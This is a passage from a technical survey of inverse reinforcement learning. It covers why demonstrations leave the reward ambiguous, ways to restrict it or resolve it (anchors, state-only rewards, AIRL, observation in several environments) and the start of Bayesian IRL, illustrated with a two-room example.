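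When outcomes are random and the reward is flexible, this is essentially the only reward with which the formula reproduces the demonstrator's paths. If the demonstrator gave up something now to reach a better state later, the learned reward makes the sacrifice rewarding in itself. Cao and colleagues warn that such a reward may not transfer to other transition probabilities. Kang makes a similar point about later methods that start from the same formula. These methods first learn the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), and splitting it into immediate reward and future value requires a separate argument.

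When outcomes are certain, however, the 2008 model does plan ahead for a given reward, so "myopic" is too strong a description of the model itself. In Ziebart and colleagues' example with three equally good routes, the driver favoured the road to the fork because two of the routes lay beyond it, whereas a short-sighted driver would have ignored what lay beyond the fork. The short-sightedness arises when a learner settles on the log-policy reward even though other rewards would fit equally well.

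### Three behavioural models compared

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares soft optimality with exact optimality and with Boltzmann rationality. It uses the last term for the action-based model from the taxi test, not for the path model. The results for a demonstrator who follows the assumed model are as follows:

| Behavioural model | Freedom left in r(s, a) | What an unlimited record settles in the same environment |
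|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, may omit some optimal actions | Any reward that makes the observed actions optimal | At least one optimal policy |
| Exactly optimal, takes every optimal action | Any reward that makes exactly the observed actions optimal | All the optimal policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping | The ranking of all policies |
| Soft-optimal | Potential shaping | The ranking of all policies |

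An exactly optimal demonstrator shows which policies are best but, outside a few special cases, not how the others rank. Under the two noisy models, the demonstrator's behaviour determines the whole ranking, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses.

Boltzmann rationality and soft optimality leave the same amount of freedom in choosing a reward, but they can lead to different rewards. A soft-optimal demonstrator expects an entropy bonus in later states, and a Boltzmann-rational one does not. In the two rooms, the rewards inferred under the two models differ by at most a constant, because the demonstrator is equally consistent in both rooms. If the demonstrator were erratic in one room and steady in the other, the inferred rewards would differ by more than a constant.

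The same paper also allows the reward to depend on the next state, which gives rewards another way to differ without changing behaviour. In the gamble that paid 2 or 0 with equal chance, the learner could replace these rewards with 102 for a win and −100 for a loss. The average is still 1, so the demonstrator's behaviour is the same under all three models. Cao and colleagues' formula doesn't show this difference because it uses only the average reward of each action.

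### Why a fitted reward may not transfer

The ranking of policies holds only for the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Suppose the transition probabilities change, and let E' stand for averages in the new environment. Subtracting v(s) − γE'[v(s')] from any reward is potential shaping in the new environment, so it leaves the new soft-optimal policy unchanged. Applied to a fitted reward, this subtraction leaves

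λ log π(a|s) + γ(E'[v(s')] − E[v(s')]).

In the new environment, a fitted reward acts like the log-policy reward plus a correction for how much the change altered where each action leads. The correction depends on v, which the old demonstrations do not constrain at all. If v is constant, the correction is zero and the demonstrator should keep taking the same actions, even if those actions now have different effects.

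A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. If γ becomes γ', the fitted reward acts like λ log π(a|s) + (γ' − γ)E[v(s')]. When γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the two rooms, the agent still goes to B 80% of the time under the log-policy reward, but 92% under the room reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is a general limit. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. For all three behavioural models, if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, then some pairs of rewards that fit a given record are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, as long as the choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

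The gamble shows how a small change can do this. If the coin now wins 60% of the time, the original gamble is worth 1.2, compared with 1 for the sure reward. If a win is instead worth 102 and a loss −100, the gamble is worth 21.2, so the demonstrator should almost always take it. If a win is worth −98 and a loss 100, which also fits the old behaviour, the gamble is worth −18.8 and the demonstrator should almost never take it.

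These are worst cases, and when the change is small, they arise only with extreme rewards. In the two rooms, suppose "move" in A starts to fail 1% of the time. If v(B) − v(A) = 1,000, the demonstrator would press "move" only about 9% of the time instead of 80%. But that reward contains penalties and bonuses of hundreds of units that cancelled in the original building, and a designer could reasonably exclude it by limiting the size of the rewards. A size limit offers much less protection against a large change. After the buttons were swapped, two rewards with no entry larger than 3 gave opposite predictions.

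## Restricting the form of the reward

The swapped buttons led to opposite predictions because the demonstrations leave one number, v(s), free in each state. We can fix these numbers if we already know something about the reward. If we know what one action is worth in every state, or that a person cares which room they are in but not which button they press, there may be only one reward left, up to an added constant.

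### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action, and typically set it to zero. Kang restates a 2002 theorem by Magnac and Thesmar that, under this assumption, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine every other reward.

The recovery starts with V. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For the anchor action a_s, the immediate reward is zero, so Q(s, a_s) is just the discounted value of the next state. Therefore

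V(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s') | s, a_s].

The only unknown here is V, and the equation has a single solution when γ is below 1. Q and r follow:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s),

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')].

If "stay" earns zero in both rooms, then for the demonstrator who heads for B 80% of the time, with γ = 0.5, V(A) = 1.61 + 0.5V(A), so V(A) = 3.22, and V(B) = 0.22 + 0.5V(B), so V(B) = 0.45. The reward for "move" is then 2.77 in A and −2.77 in B. On this account, the demonstrator enjoys going to B and dislikes leaving it, but gets nothing from staying in either room.

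### Whether the anchor is harmless

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can explain. That is correct, and the choice of anchor makes no difference when comparing policies in the same building, where shaping cancels. It matters a great deal once the buttons swap effects. All four rewards below fit the original record exactly:

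| Assumption | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Presses "move" in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" earns 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | 98% |
| "Move" earns 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 61% |
| The two buttons average 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Only the room matters | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 20% |

Predictions like these require the anchor's true reward to be the same in every state, though it need not be zero. If "stay" were worth 5 everywhere, setting it to zero would lower every reward by 5 and change no behaviour. But if "stay" is worth more in B than in A, the method wrongly attributes the difference to the other button.

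Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In Kang's example, a model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. A new engine costs about the same however worn the old one is, so a constant reward is plausible. "Buy nothing" is harder to defend as an anchor for a shopper, though it seems natural, because buying no coffee is worse with an empty cupboard than with a full one. A model that sets the reward to zero in both cases may predict purchases well at first but poorly once the shop starts selling bigger packs.

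Van der Laan and colleagues allow a wider class of normalisations. The researcher picks a reference policy ν and fixes the average reward under it in each state:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

If ν always takes one action, the constraint is the anchor assumption. If ν takes all actions equally often and g is zero, it is the constraint in the third row of the table. Exactly one bounded reward provably fits both the policy and the constraint.

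The values g(s) can also come from a separate study that measured the rewards of actions drawn from ν, by setting g(s) to the average reward measured in each state. If the study found that "stay" is worth 2.77 more in B than in A, this would lead to the room reward, and so to the right prediction for someone who cares only about rooms. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for quantities computed from a normalised reward. These intervals account for sampling error, but not for error from choosing the wrong g.

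### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the room, both buttons in a room must earn the same reward. In the two-room example, this leaves only the room reward in the last row of the table, with v(B) − v(A) = 2.77.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits exactly when a single v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s) = γ(E[v(s') | s, a] − E[v(s') | s, a0])

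for every state and action, where a0 is any fixed action used for comparison. Suppose the demonstrator heads for B 80% of the time from A, but stays in B only 60% of the time. The choices in A require v(B) − v(A) = 2.77 and the choices in B require 0.81, so no reward on rooms alone can fit.

For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise that makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. Here it gives a reward about 2 higher in B than in A, plus a bonus of 0.49 for pressing "move" in either room. That describes someone who likes B and mildly likes moving.

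A state-only reward that fits may not be the only one. For it to be unique, the demonstrator's choices must compare every pair of states, at least indirectly. When outcomes are certain, two states are linked if some state offers a choice between them. Cao and colleagues prove that the state-only reward is then unique, up to a constant, exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The two rooms meet this condition because each offers a choice between A and B.

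It fails for someone who chooses a café every morning and a restaurant every evening, and so never chooses between a café and a restaurant. Adding 1 to the reward of every café and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every restaurant changes none of their choices, so we can't tell from the record whether this person prefers cafés or restaurants.

Whether the reward is unique also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the state in the two-room model also includes the last button pressed, so that the reward can depend on which button it was. From room A, the next state is now "in A after stay" or "in B after move". From room B, it is "in B after stay" or "in A after move". These two pairs have no state in common, so nothing links them and the reward is no longer unique.

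### Using a known ending

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) allows the reward to depend on the action, but requires the reward function to stay the same at every step of a task that ends after a known number of steps.

In the two-room example, the ending helps because the room reward and the log-policy reward lead to different behaviour only at the last press. There, someone with the room reward presses each button half the time, while someone with the log-policy reward, who likes the buttons themselves, still presses the usual one 80% of the time.

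For tasks where each action has only one possible outcome and there is a single starting state, Kim and colleagues turn this into a test on a graph. Each state-action pair is a node, with an arrow to every pair that can come next. If every node is reachable from every other, a long enough task identifies the reward, up to a constant, exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. The cafés and restaurants fail this test too, because every loop in their graph has an even length.

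If the agent can stay put in even one place, this creates a loop of length 1, which is enough to pass the test. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

The method can fail when actions have random outcomes. In one counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so a soft-optimal agent acts at random even if one state is much better than the rest. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random outcomes, provided that the actions available in each state give as many independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

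Assuming a known ending also demands a lot of the demonstrator, who has to know when the task will end and plan for it. The learner needs many complete runs, because the policy can be different at each step.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The methods above need the demonstrator's action probabilities and the transition probabilities in every state, which are hard to get for a robot with continuous movements. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which trains neural networks on sampled steps instead. AIRL trains a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. The policy learns to act like the demonstrator, and the discriminator learns to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's.

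The discriminator gives each step from s to s' a score,

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g and h are neural networks. The designers intend g to learn the reward and h to absorb any potential shaping. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the demonstrator is

D(s, a, s') = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy. Dividing by a sum that includes π corrects for how often the learner itself takes the action.

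Each round of training collects new steps from the learner, then adjusts g and h so that D is high for the demonstrator's steps and low for the learner's. It then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises the score plus the entropy of its choices.

Suppose the learner starts by pressing each button half the time, and the discriminator receives equally many presses in room A from the learner and the demonstrator. The demonstrator makes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, of the "move" presses and 29% of the "stay" presses. The learner's reward is therefore 0.47 for "move" and −0.92 for "stay", which pushes it towards "move". Once it presses "move" 80% of the time, D is one half for both buttons and the reward no longer favours either.

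At that point exp(f) equals the demonstrator's action probability, so f = log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the true reward depends only on the state and outcomes are certain, this equals

r(s) + γV(s') − V(s),

which has the same form as the score. The intended solution is g = r and h = V. In the two rooms, the scores of the two buttons in A give h(B) − h(A) = 2.77, and comparing the rooms then gives g(B) − g(A) = 2.77, as before.

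Kang points out that the final score contains nothing beyond the demonstrator's action probabilities, which a researcher could also estimate directly. The adversarial game is a practical way to learn from samples, while letting g depend only on the state singles out one reward.

### Does the learned reward transfer?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and planning with it produced an optimal policy under new transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, planning with the learned reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

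They then ran two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze by going round a wall on the left. In the test maze, the way round was on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each method learned a reward from demonstrations in the original task, and a new policy then trained on that reward in the changed one. These are the mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

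| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method (GAN-GCL), state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method (GAN-GCL), states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied by GAIL, with no reward learned | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

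In the maze, state-only AIRL nearly matched training on the true reward. The other learned rewards favoured the old route, which was now blocked. In the ant task, AIRL was the only method whose ant moved forwards, which it did by turning to face the right way and crawling on its hind legs. But its score was well under half that of training on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze result better than the ant result.

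The most useful comparison in the table is between the two versions of AIRL, because they differ only in what g may depend on. The failure of GAN-GCL is weaker evidence about state-only rewards, because that method scores whole trajectories at once and performed badly even when the environment did not change.

### When the split is unique

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual short version of the theory, that AIRL identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. Kang proves this under four conditions and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of them fails.

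The true reward and g must both depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, potential shaping becomes possible again, because g can compensate for any choice of h. This is consistent with the unrestricted version's failure in the maze.

Outcomes must also be certain. Suppose "move" in A fails 10% of the time and leaves the demonstrator in A. A failed "move" and a successful "stay" then both go from A to A, so they get the same score, g(A) + γh(A) − h(A). But the score should equal the log-probability of the button pressed, and the demonstrator presses one button four times as often as the other, so no g and h can give the right score for both.

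Kang describes a later variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its average over possible next states. This removes the contradiction but doesn't guarantee a unique reward. For example, suppose three rooms, A, B and C, each have the same two buttons. One button leads to B, and the other leads to A or C with equal chance. The demonstrator can choose between B and the gamble, but never between A and C. Adding 1 to the reward of A and subtracting 1 from the reward of C leaves the gamble's average unchanged, so the original and altered rewards both fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

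This example also shows a gap in the condition in Fu and colleagues' theorem. They link two states if some state can reach both in one step, and by that definition all three rooms are linked. Cao and colleagues object that the definition doesn't make the role of actions precise. In the extreme case, a building has a single button that leads to a random room. Every room is then linked to every other, although the occupant never makes a choice.

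When the outcome of each action is certain, the links have to connect all the states, which rules out the cafés and restaurants. The agent must also be able to enter every state from somewhere. If people pass through a lobby only at the start, its reward could be anything, because no choice leads to it.

The last condition is that training solves the game exactly. If the policy hasn't matched the demonstrator, or the networks can't represent the right score, f no longer equals log π and the argument no longer applies. Neural-network training rarely meets this condition exactly, so the maze and ant results show how the method can work in practice but are not applications of the theorem.

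### Few changes and few features

The ambiguity is worse when people's goals change during a task, because v can then take a new value in every state at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies two assumptions that reduce this ambiguity in tasks of fixed length.

The first rule is that the reward changes as few times as possible. In the example of the two rooms, suppose the demonstrator heads for B 80% of the time and then presses at random on the last step. The room reward explains all of this behaviour without changing, while the log-policy reward would have to change just before the end, so the rule selects the room reward.

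Minimising the number of changes in the reward is hard in general, but here a simple algorithm does it exactly in polynomial time. It starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then repeats this on the steps before that stretch until it reaches the start.

Taking the longest stretch each time is safe because whether one reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the values that come after it. Shaping the reward by the same potential at every step of the stretch can offset any difference in those values. The proof by Shehab and colleagues adjusts the reward only at the final step, which would itself be a change of reward, but shaping every step fixes the argument. Many rewards may still explain a short stretch, and the algorithm picks one of them.

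The other assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the learner doesn't know in advance. Someone's reward over a day might combine the appeal of food and the appeal of rest, with weights that vary by the hour. If each column of a table lists the rewards at one step, the number of features needed is the rank of the table. Minimising rank is also hard, so Shehab and colleagues replace it with a convex approximation. Even the correct rewards would not be enough to identify the features, because "food" and "rest" span the same rewards as "food plus rest" and "food minus rest".

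They report that, in several grid worlds, their rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Both assumptions favour simple explanations, but people's motives may not be simple. A person who gradually gets hungrier has a reward that changes at every step, but the rule would model it with the fewest sudden changes that fit the data.

### When the restriction is wrong

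A wrong restriction can worsen performance even when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared the two versions of AIRL on ordinary imitation tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, close to the demonstrator's 1,811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. One possible reason is that running tasks usually subtract a penalty for large motor commands, which a reward that depends only on states can't represent. On the other three tasks, the state-only version did only slightly or moderately worse.

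A wrong restriction can fit the behaviour perfectly, so poor imitation won't always reveal the mistake. Someone with the log-policy reward, who cares only about the buttons, exactly satisfies Cao and colleagues' test for a state-only reward. A learner that assumes a state-only reward will infer that this person wants to be in B, and its predictions will fail once the buttons swap effects. More demonstrations in the original building would only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. It would have to observe the same person in a building where the buttons work differently to discover the mistake.

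## Observing the same demonstrator in several settings

Watching the same person in a second building can expose a wrong restriction, and it can also make the restriction unnecessary. Amin and Singh set aside added constants and changes of scale, which no observation can settle. They call the rest of the ambiguity "experimental unidentifiability" because the right experiment would remove it. On this view, a rule such as the widest margin chooses among rewards that could be distinguished with more varied evidence.

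### A shorter horizon in the two rooms

With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the demonstrator who heads for B 80% of the time could have either the room reward, which gives B 2.77 more reward than A, or the log-policy reward, which depends only on which button is pressed.

Now suppose the same person acts with γ = 0.25. An experimenter could arrange this by closing the building with probability one half after each press and telling the demonstrator about this rule. This works because each press then halves the chance that later rewards arrive.

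Under the room reward, heading for B is worth γ × 2.77 more than heading for A. Lowering γ reduces this difference from 1.39 (log 4) to 0.69 (log 2), so the odds of heading for B fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or from 80% to 67% of the time. Under the log-policy reward, both rooms have the same value, so the demonstrator still heads for B 80% of the time.

The other rewards that fit the first record make other predictions. If d stands for v(B) − v(A), the number that the first record leaves free, the probability of heading for B is now 4/(4 + e^(d/4)):

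| d | Heads for B at γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 (log-policy reward) | 80% |
| 1.39 | 74% |
| 2.77 (room reward) | 67% |
| 5.55 | 50% |

Each value of d gives a different percentage, so observing 67% fixes d at 2.77. Only the room reward fits the observations, up to an added constant. The learner has therefore inferred, rather than assumed, that the demonstrator cares about rooms and not buttons.

### Where two families of rewards meet

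Each record leaves a family of rewards, with one free number per state. A record from a different environment leaves a different family, and the true reward belongs to both. If two rewards fit both records, the difference between them must be potential shaping in both environments at once. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

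holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Here γ̃ and Ẽ are the discount factor and the average over next states in the second environment. They prove that such a pair leaves at most one reward, up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this condition that a computer can check. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γ₁P_a from the first environment beside I − γ₂P_a from the second, then stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, but its rank cannot exceed 2n − 1, because adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping in every environment. The two records identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. For the two rooms at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, the rank is 3, as required.

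When only the discount factor changes between settings, the test reduces to the condition that makes a state-only reward unique in a single environment. A second discount factor therefore helps identify the reward in the two-room example, but not in the example of the person who alternates between cafés and restaurants.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many environments we observe the demonstrator in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems that include a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of what the demonstrator does. We can watch someone carry an umbrella for years without learning whether they enjoy rain, because none of their choices affects the weather. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the weather stays outside their control.

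Many users also don't need to identify the reward fully. Someone planning in a particular third environment can check whether observing a demonstrator there would narrow the family of rewards further. If it wouldn't, every reward that fits the behaviour in the first two environments gives the right policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues provide a rank test for this too.

They tried both tests in simulations where the learner had the demonstrators' exact policies. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum. On a 100-square grid, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates, and again from two who differed only in their discount factor.

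They then added a wind that the agent could not influence, which made the reward unidentifiable. Four demonstrators with different wind patterns were still enough to plan correctly for any other wind pattern, and using more demonstrators did not help.

The last test used a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. Two demonstrators were not enough to identify the reward, because they gave a rank of 552 and identification needed 799. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the same two demonstrators determined all three weights exactly.

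### Letting the learner choose the settings

Amin and Singh asked how many environments a learner needs if it can design them freely. They assumed an exactly optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state. The learner first finds the best state through a knockout tournament, in which it pairs off the states, lets the demonstrator choose within each pair, and keeps the winners for the next round. It finds the worst state in the same way.

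Then, in every other state s, it offers a choice between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The learner raises α if the demonstrator gambles and lowers it if they stay. The α at which the demonstrator is indifferent shows where s lies between the worst and best states. The learner can run these searches in all the states at once, so d states and an accuracy of ε require O(log(d/ε)) environments. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 20.

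Cao and colleagues usually need only two environments because their demonstrator makes mistakes, whose frequency carries extra information.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner adds known rewards to the demonstrator's own. In each state, the demonstrator can stay or leave for a reference state, and the learner adjusts the added reward for staying until it finds the value at which the demonstrator is indifferent between the two. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks, regardless of the number of states. If the demonstrator's rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks give an accuracy of 0.01.

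They also considered a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It acts on its best guess and sees a demonstration only when its policy falls short by more than ε. Each mistake rules out about half of the remaining candidate rewards, and the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, where d is now the number of unknown reward weights. With 10 weights and ε = 0.1, their bound is about 1,065 mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε). The learner may never identify the reward, but in that case it already performs well on the tasks it faces.

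Real experimenters usually have a limited choice of settings. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their method picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of picking mazes. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried.

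In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) observe the demonstrator in the environment where they expect a policy based on their current knowledge of the reward to perform worst. They keep a probability distribution over rewards, find the policy with the smallest expected loss in each environment, and pick the environment where that loss is largest. In one example, a demonstrator walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator would visit the same goal every time. Observing the demonstrator in three mazes chosen by this method revealed all three goals and most of the lava.

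Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide the first such method with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed. They estimate how strongly behaviour in each available environment depends on parts of the reward that earlier records have left uncertain, and they observe the demonstrator where that dependence is strongest. After a warm-up that visits every environment in turn, the worst loss across the environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

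With 100 random mazes to choose from, the method without its warm-up did as well with 20 trajectories as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up, which the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid these mazes because no policy loses much in them.

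Villin and colleagues also planned with the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments, after 100 trajectories from a set of 10. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the 10 training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more alike than others:

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
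| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, reward learned | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behaviour copied | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments were evenly varied, most of the benefit came from using more than one, and choosing among them added little. Choosing among them mattered more in the uneven set, where visiting each environment in turn wasted trajectories on near-duplicates. The last two rows show that a reward learned in a single setting transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour.

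### When the settings are too alike

The rank test is pass or fail, but real data contain sampling error. Suppose γ falls from 0.5 to 0.49 instead of 0.25. The two rooms still pass the test, but the room reward now predicts 79.6% and the log-policy reward 80%. Even a learner that knows the original 80% exactly would need over 30,000 presses at the new discount factor for this gap to be twice the sampling error, compared with about 50 at γ = 0.25.

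*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly this can fail. In a version of its two-room example, room B has a reward of 1, room A has a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9. In the first building, the next room is A 75% of the time whichever button the demonstrator presses. In the second, it is A 25% of the time, except that one button in A makes staying there slightly more likely.

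The demonstrator has almost no influence in either building and presses the buttons almost at random. A reward that makes B the worse room therefore fits both records nearly perfectly, yet the pair of buildings passes the rank test however slight the exception in the second building is. In a third building, the buttons in B do determine whether the occupant stays. There, an agent with the true reward leaves B 34% of the time, compared with 64% for an agent with the reversed reward.

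Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass or fail with an angle. If each record narrows the reward to a line, the true reward is where the lines cross. Sampling error turns each line into a band, and two bands that cross at a narrow angle overlap for a long way. With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional, and the relevant quantity is the second principal angle θ between them. (The first is always zero, because both contain the constants.) If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

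ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound.

In one experiment, on a grid with wind from two directions, stronger wind widened the angle between the two demonstrators' environments and improved both the recovered reward and its transfer to new conditions. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator.

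The bound is far too loose to be useful for deciding how much data to collect. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the product of just two of the factors in η and σ is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe a worst case.

Planning in the new environment also adds error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore takes the new environment into account while fitting the reward, instead of fitting the reward first and planning afterwards.

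### Whether the reward stays the same

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator's reward is the same in every setting. The data can sometimes refute this assumption, because Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for there being no shared reward. In the two rooms, every reward that fits the 80% record implies that, at γ = 0.25, the demonstrator will head for B equally often from either room. If the demonstrator does so 67% of the time from A and 75% from B, no single reward explains both records. A pair of environments that passes the rank test provides n(k − 2) + 1 such checks for n states and k actions, which is one for the two rooms and 31 for a problem with 10 states and 5 actions.

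Passing the checks does not prove the assumption. Suppose the demonstrator has the log-policy reward but is more careless in the second record, so that λ is 2 instead of 1. This demonstrator also heads for B 67% of the time from both rooms, so a learner that assumes λ = 1 will wrongly infer the room reward. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases like this, but with an extra error that grows as the demonstrator departs further from the assumed model.

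The learner can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If someone wants to be in B but hasn't noticed that the buttons have swapped effects, they will keep pressing the same buttons, and the learner will infer that they like the buttons themselves.

Amin and colleagues relax the assumption by splitting the reward into two parts. One part changes with the task but is known, such as a reward for parking the car. The other part, such as courtesy to other drivers, is unknown, and they assume without testing that it stays constant. That assumption is even more doubtful when the records come from different people, as in Rolland and colleagues' set-up. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead following one person through an environment that changes over time.

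### How often such data exist

Records of one demonstrator in different settings are easiest to get where someone controls the environment. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, for example. Villin and colleagues mention robotics laboratories, which can easily change the mass or friction of an object, and driving simulators, which can change the road conditions. In both cases, it is harder to get more of the human demonstrator's time than to change the setting.

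Economists can rarely observe the same people in several settings. In the Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers had no record of the same consumers under a low tax, so they had to rely on behaviour under the high one.

A large dataset that looks varied may also contain only one environment for this purpose. The Google Maps trips had a huge number of starting points and destinations, but the roads led to the same places on every trip. More trips therefore cannot show how to divide weight between the roads into a junction and the roads out of it, and neither would closing some of the roads.

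## Keeping many rewards instead of choosing one

When nobody can observe the demonstrator in a second setting, a learner can keep every reward that fits the behaviour and look for a plan that does well across all of them. Bayesian methods give each reward a probability and plan for the average, while feasible-set methods use no probabilities and usually plan for the worst case.

### A probability for every reward

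In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical record contains too little information to single out one reward. Their method starts with a prior P(R), which is the probability of each reward before the learner sees any behaviour. It then needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if R is the true reward. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator:

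P(a|s, R) = exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/β),

where Q*(s, a) is the value under R of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. A smaller β means a more careful demonstrator. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of R is proportional to P(R) times the product of these probabilities over all the recorded actions.

In the two rooms, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose the reward depends only on the room and the learner considers three sizes for R(B) − R(A), all equally likely at first. The demonstrator heads for B in 8 of 10 presses:

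| R(B) − R(A) | Predicted share heading for B | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 2.77 | 80% | 33% | 68% |
| 5.55 | 94% | 33% | 22% |

If the demonstrator headed for B in 80 of 100 presses, the posterior probability of 2.77 would be over 99.99%.

The denominator of the likelihood depends on R, although Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant when they analyse their algorithm. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because adding 1 to every reward would then raise every Q* and make the reward look more probable without changing the behaviour it predicts.

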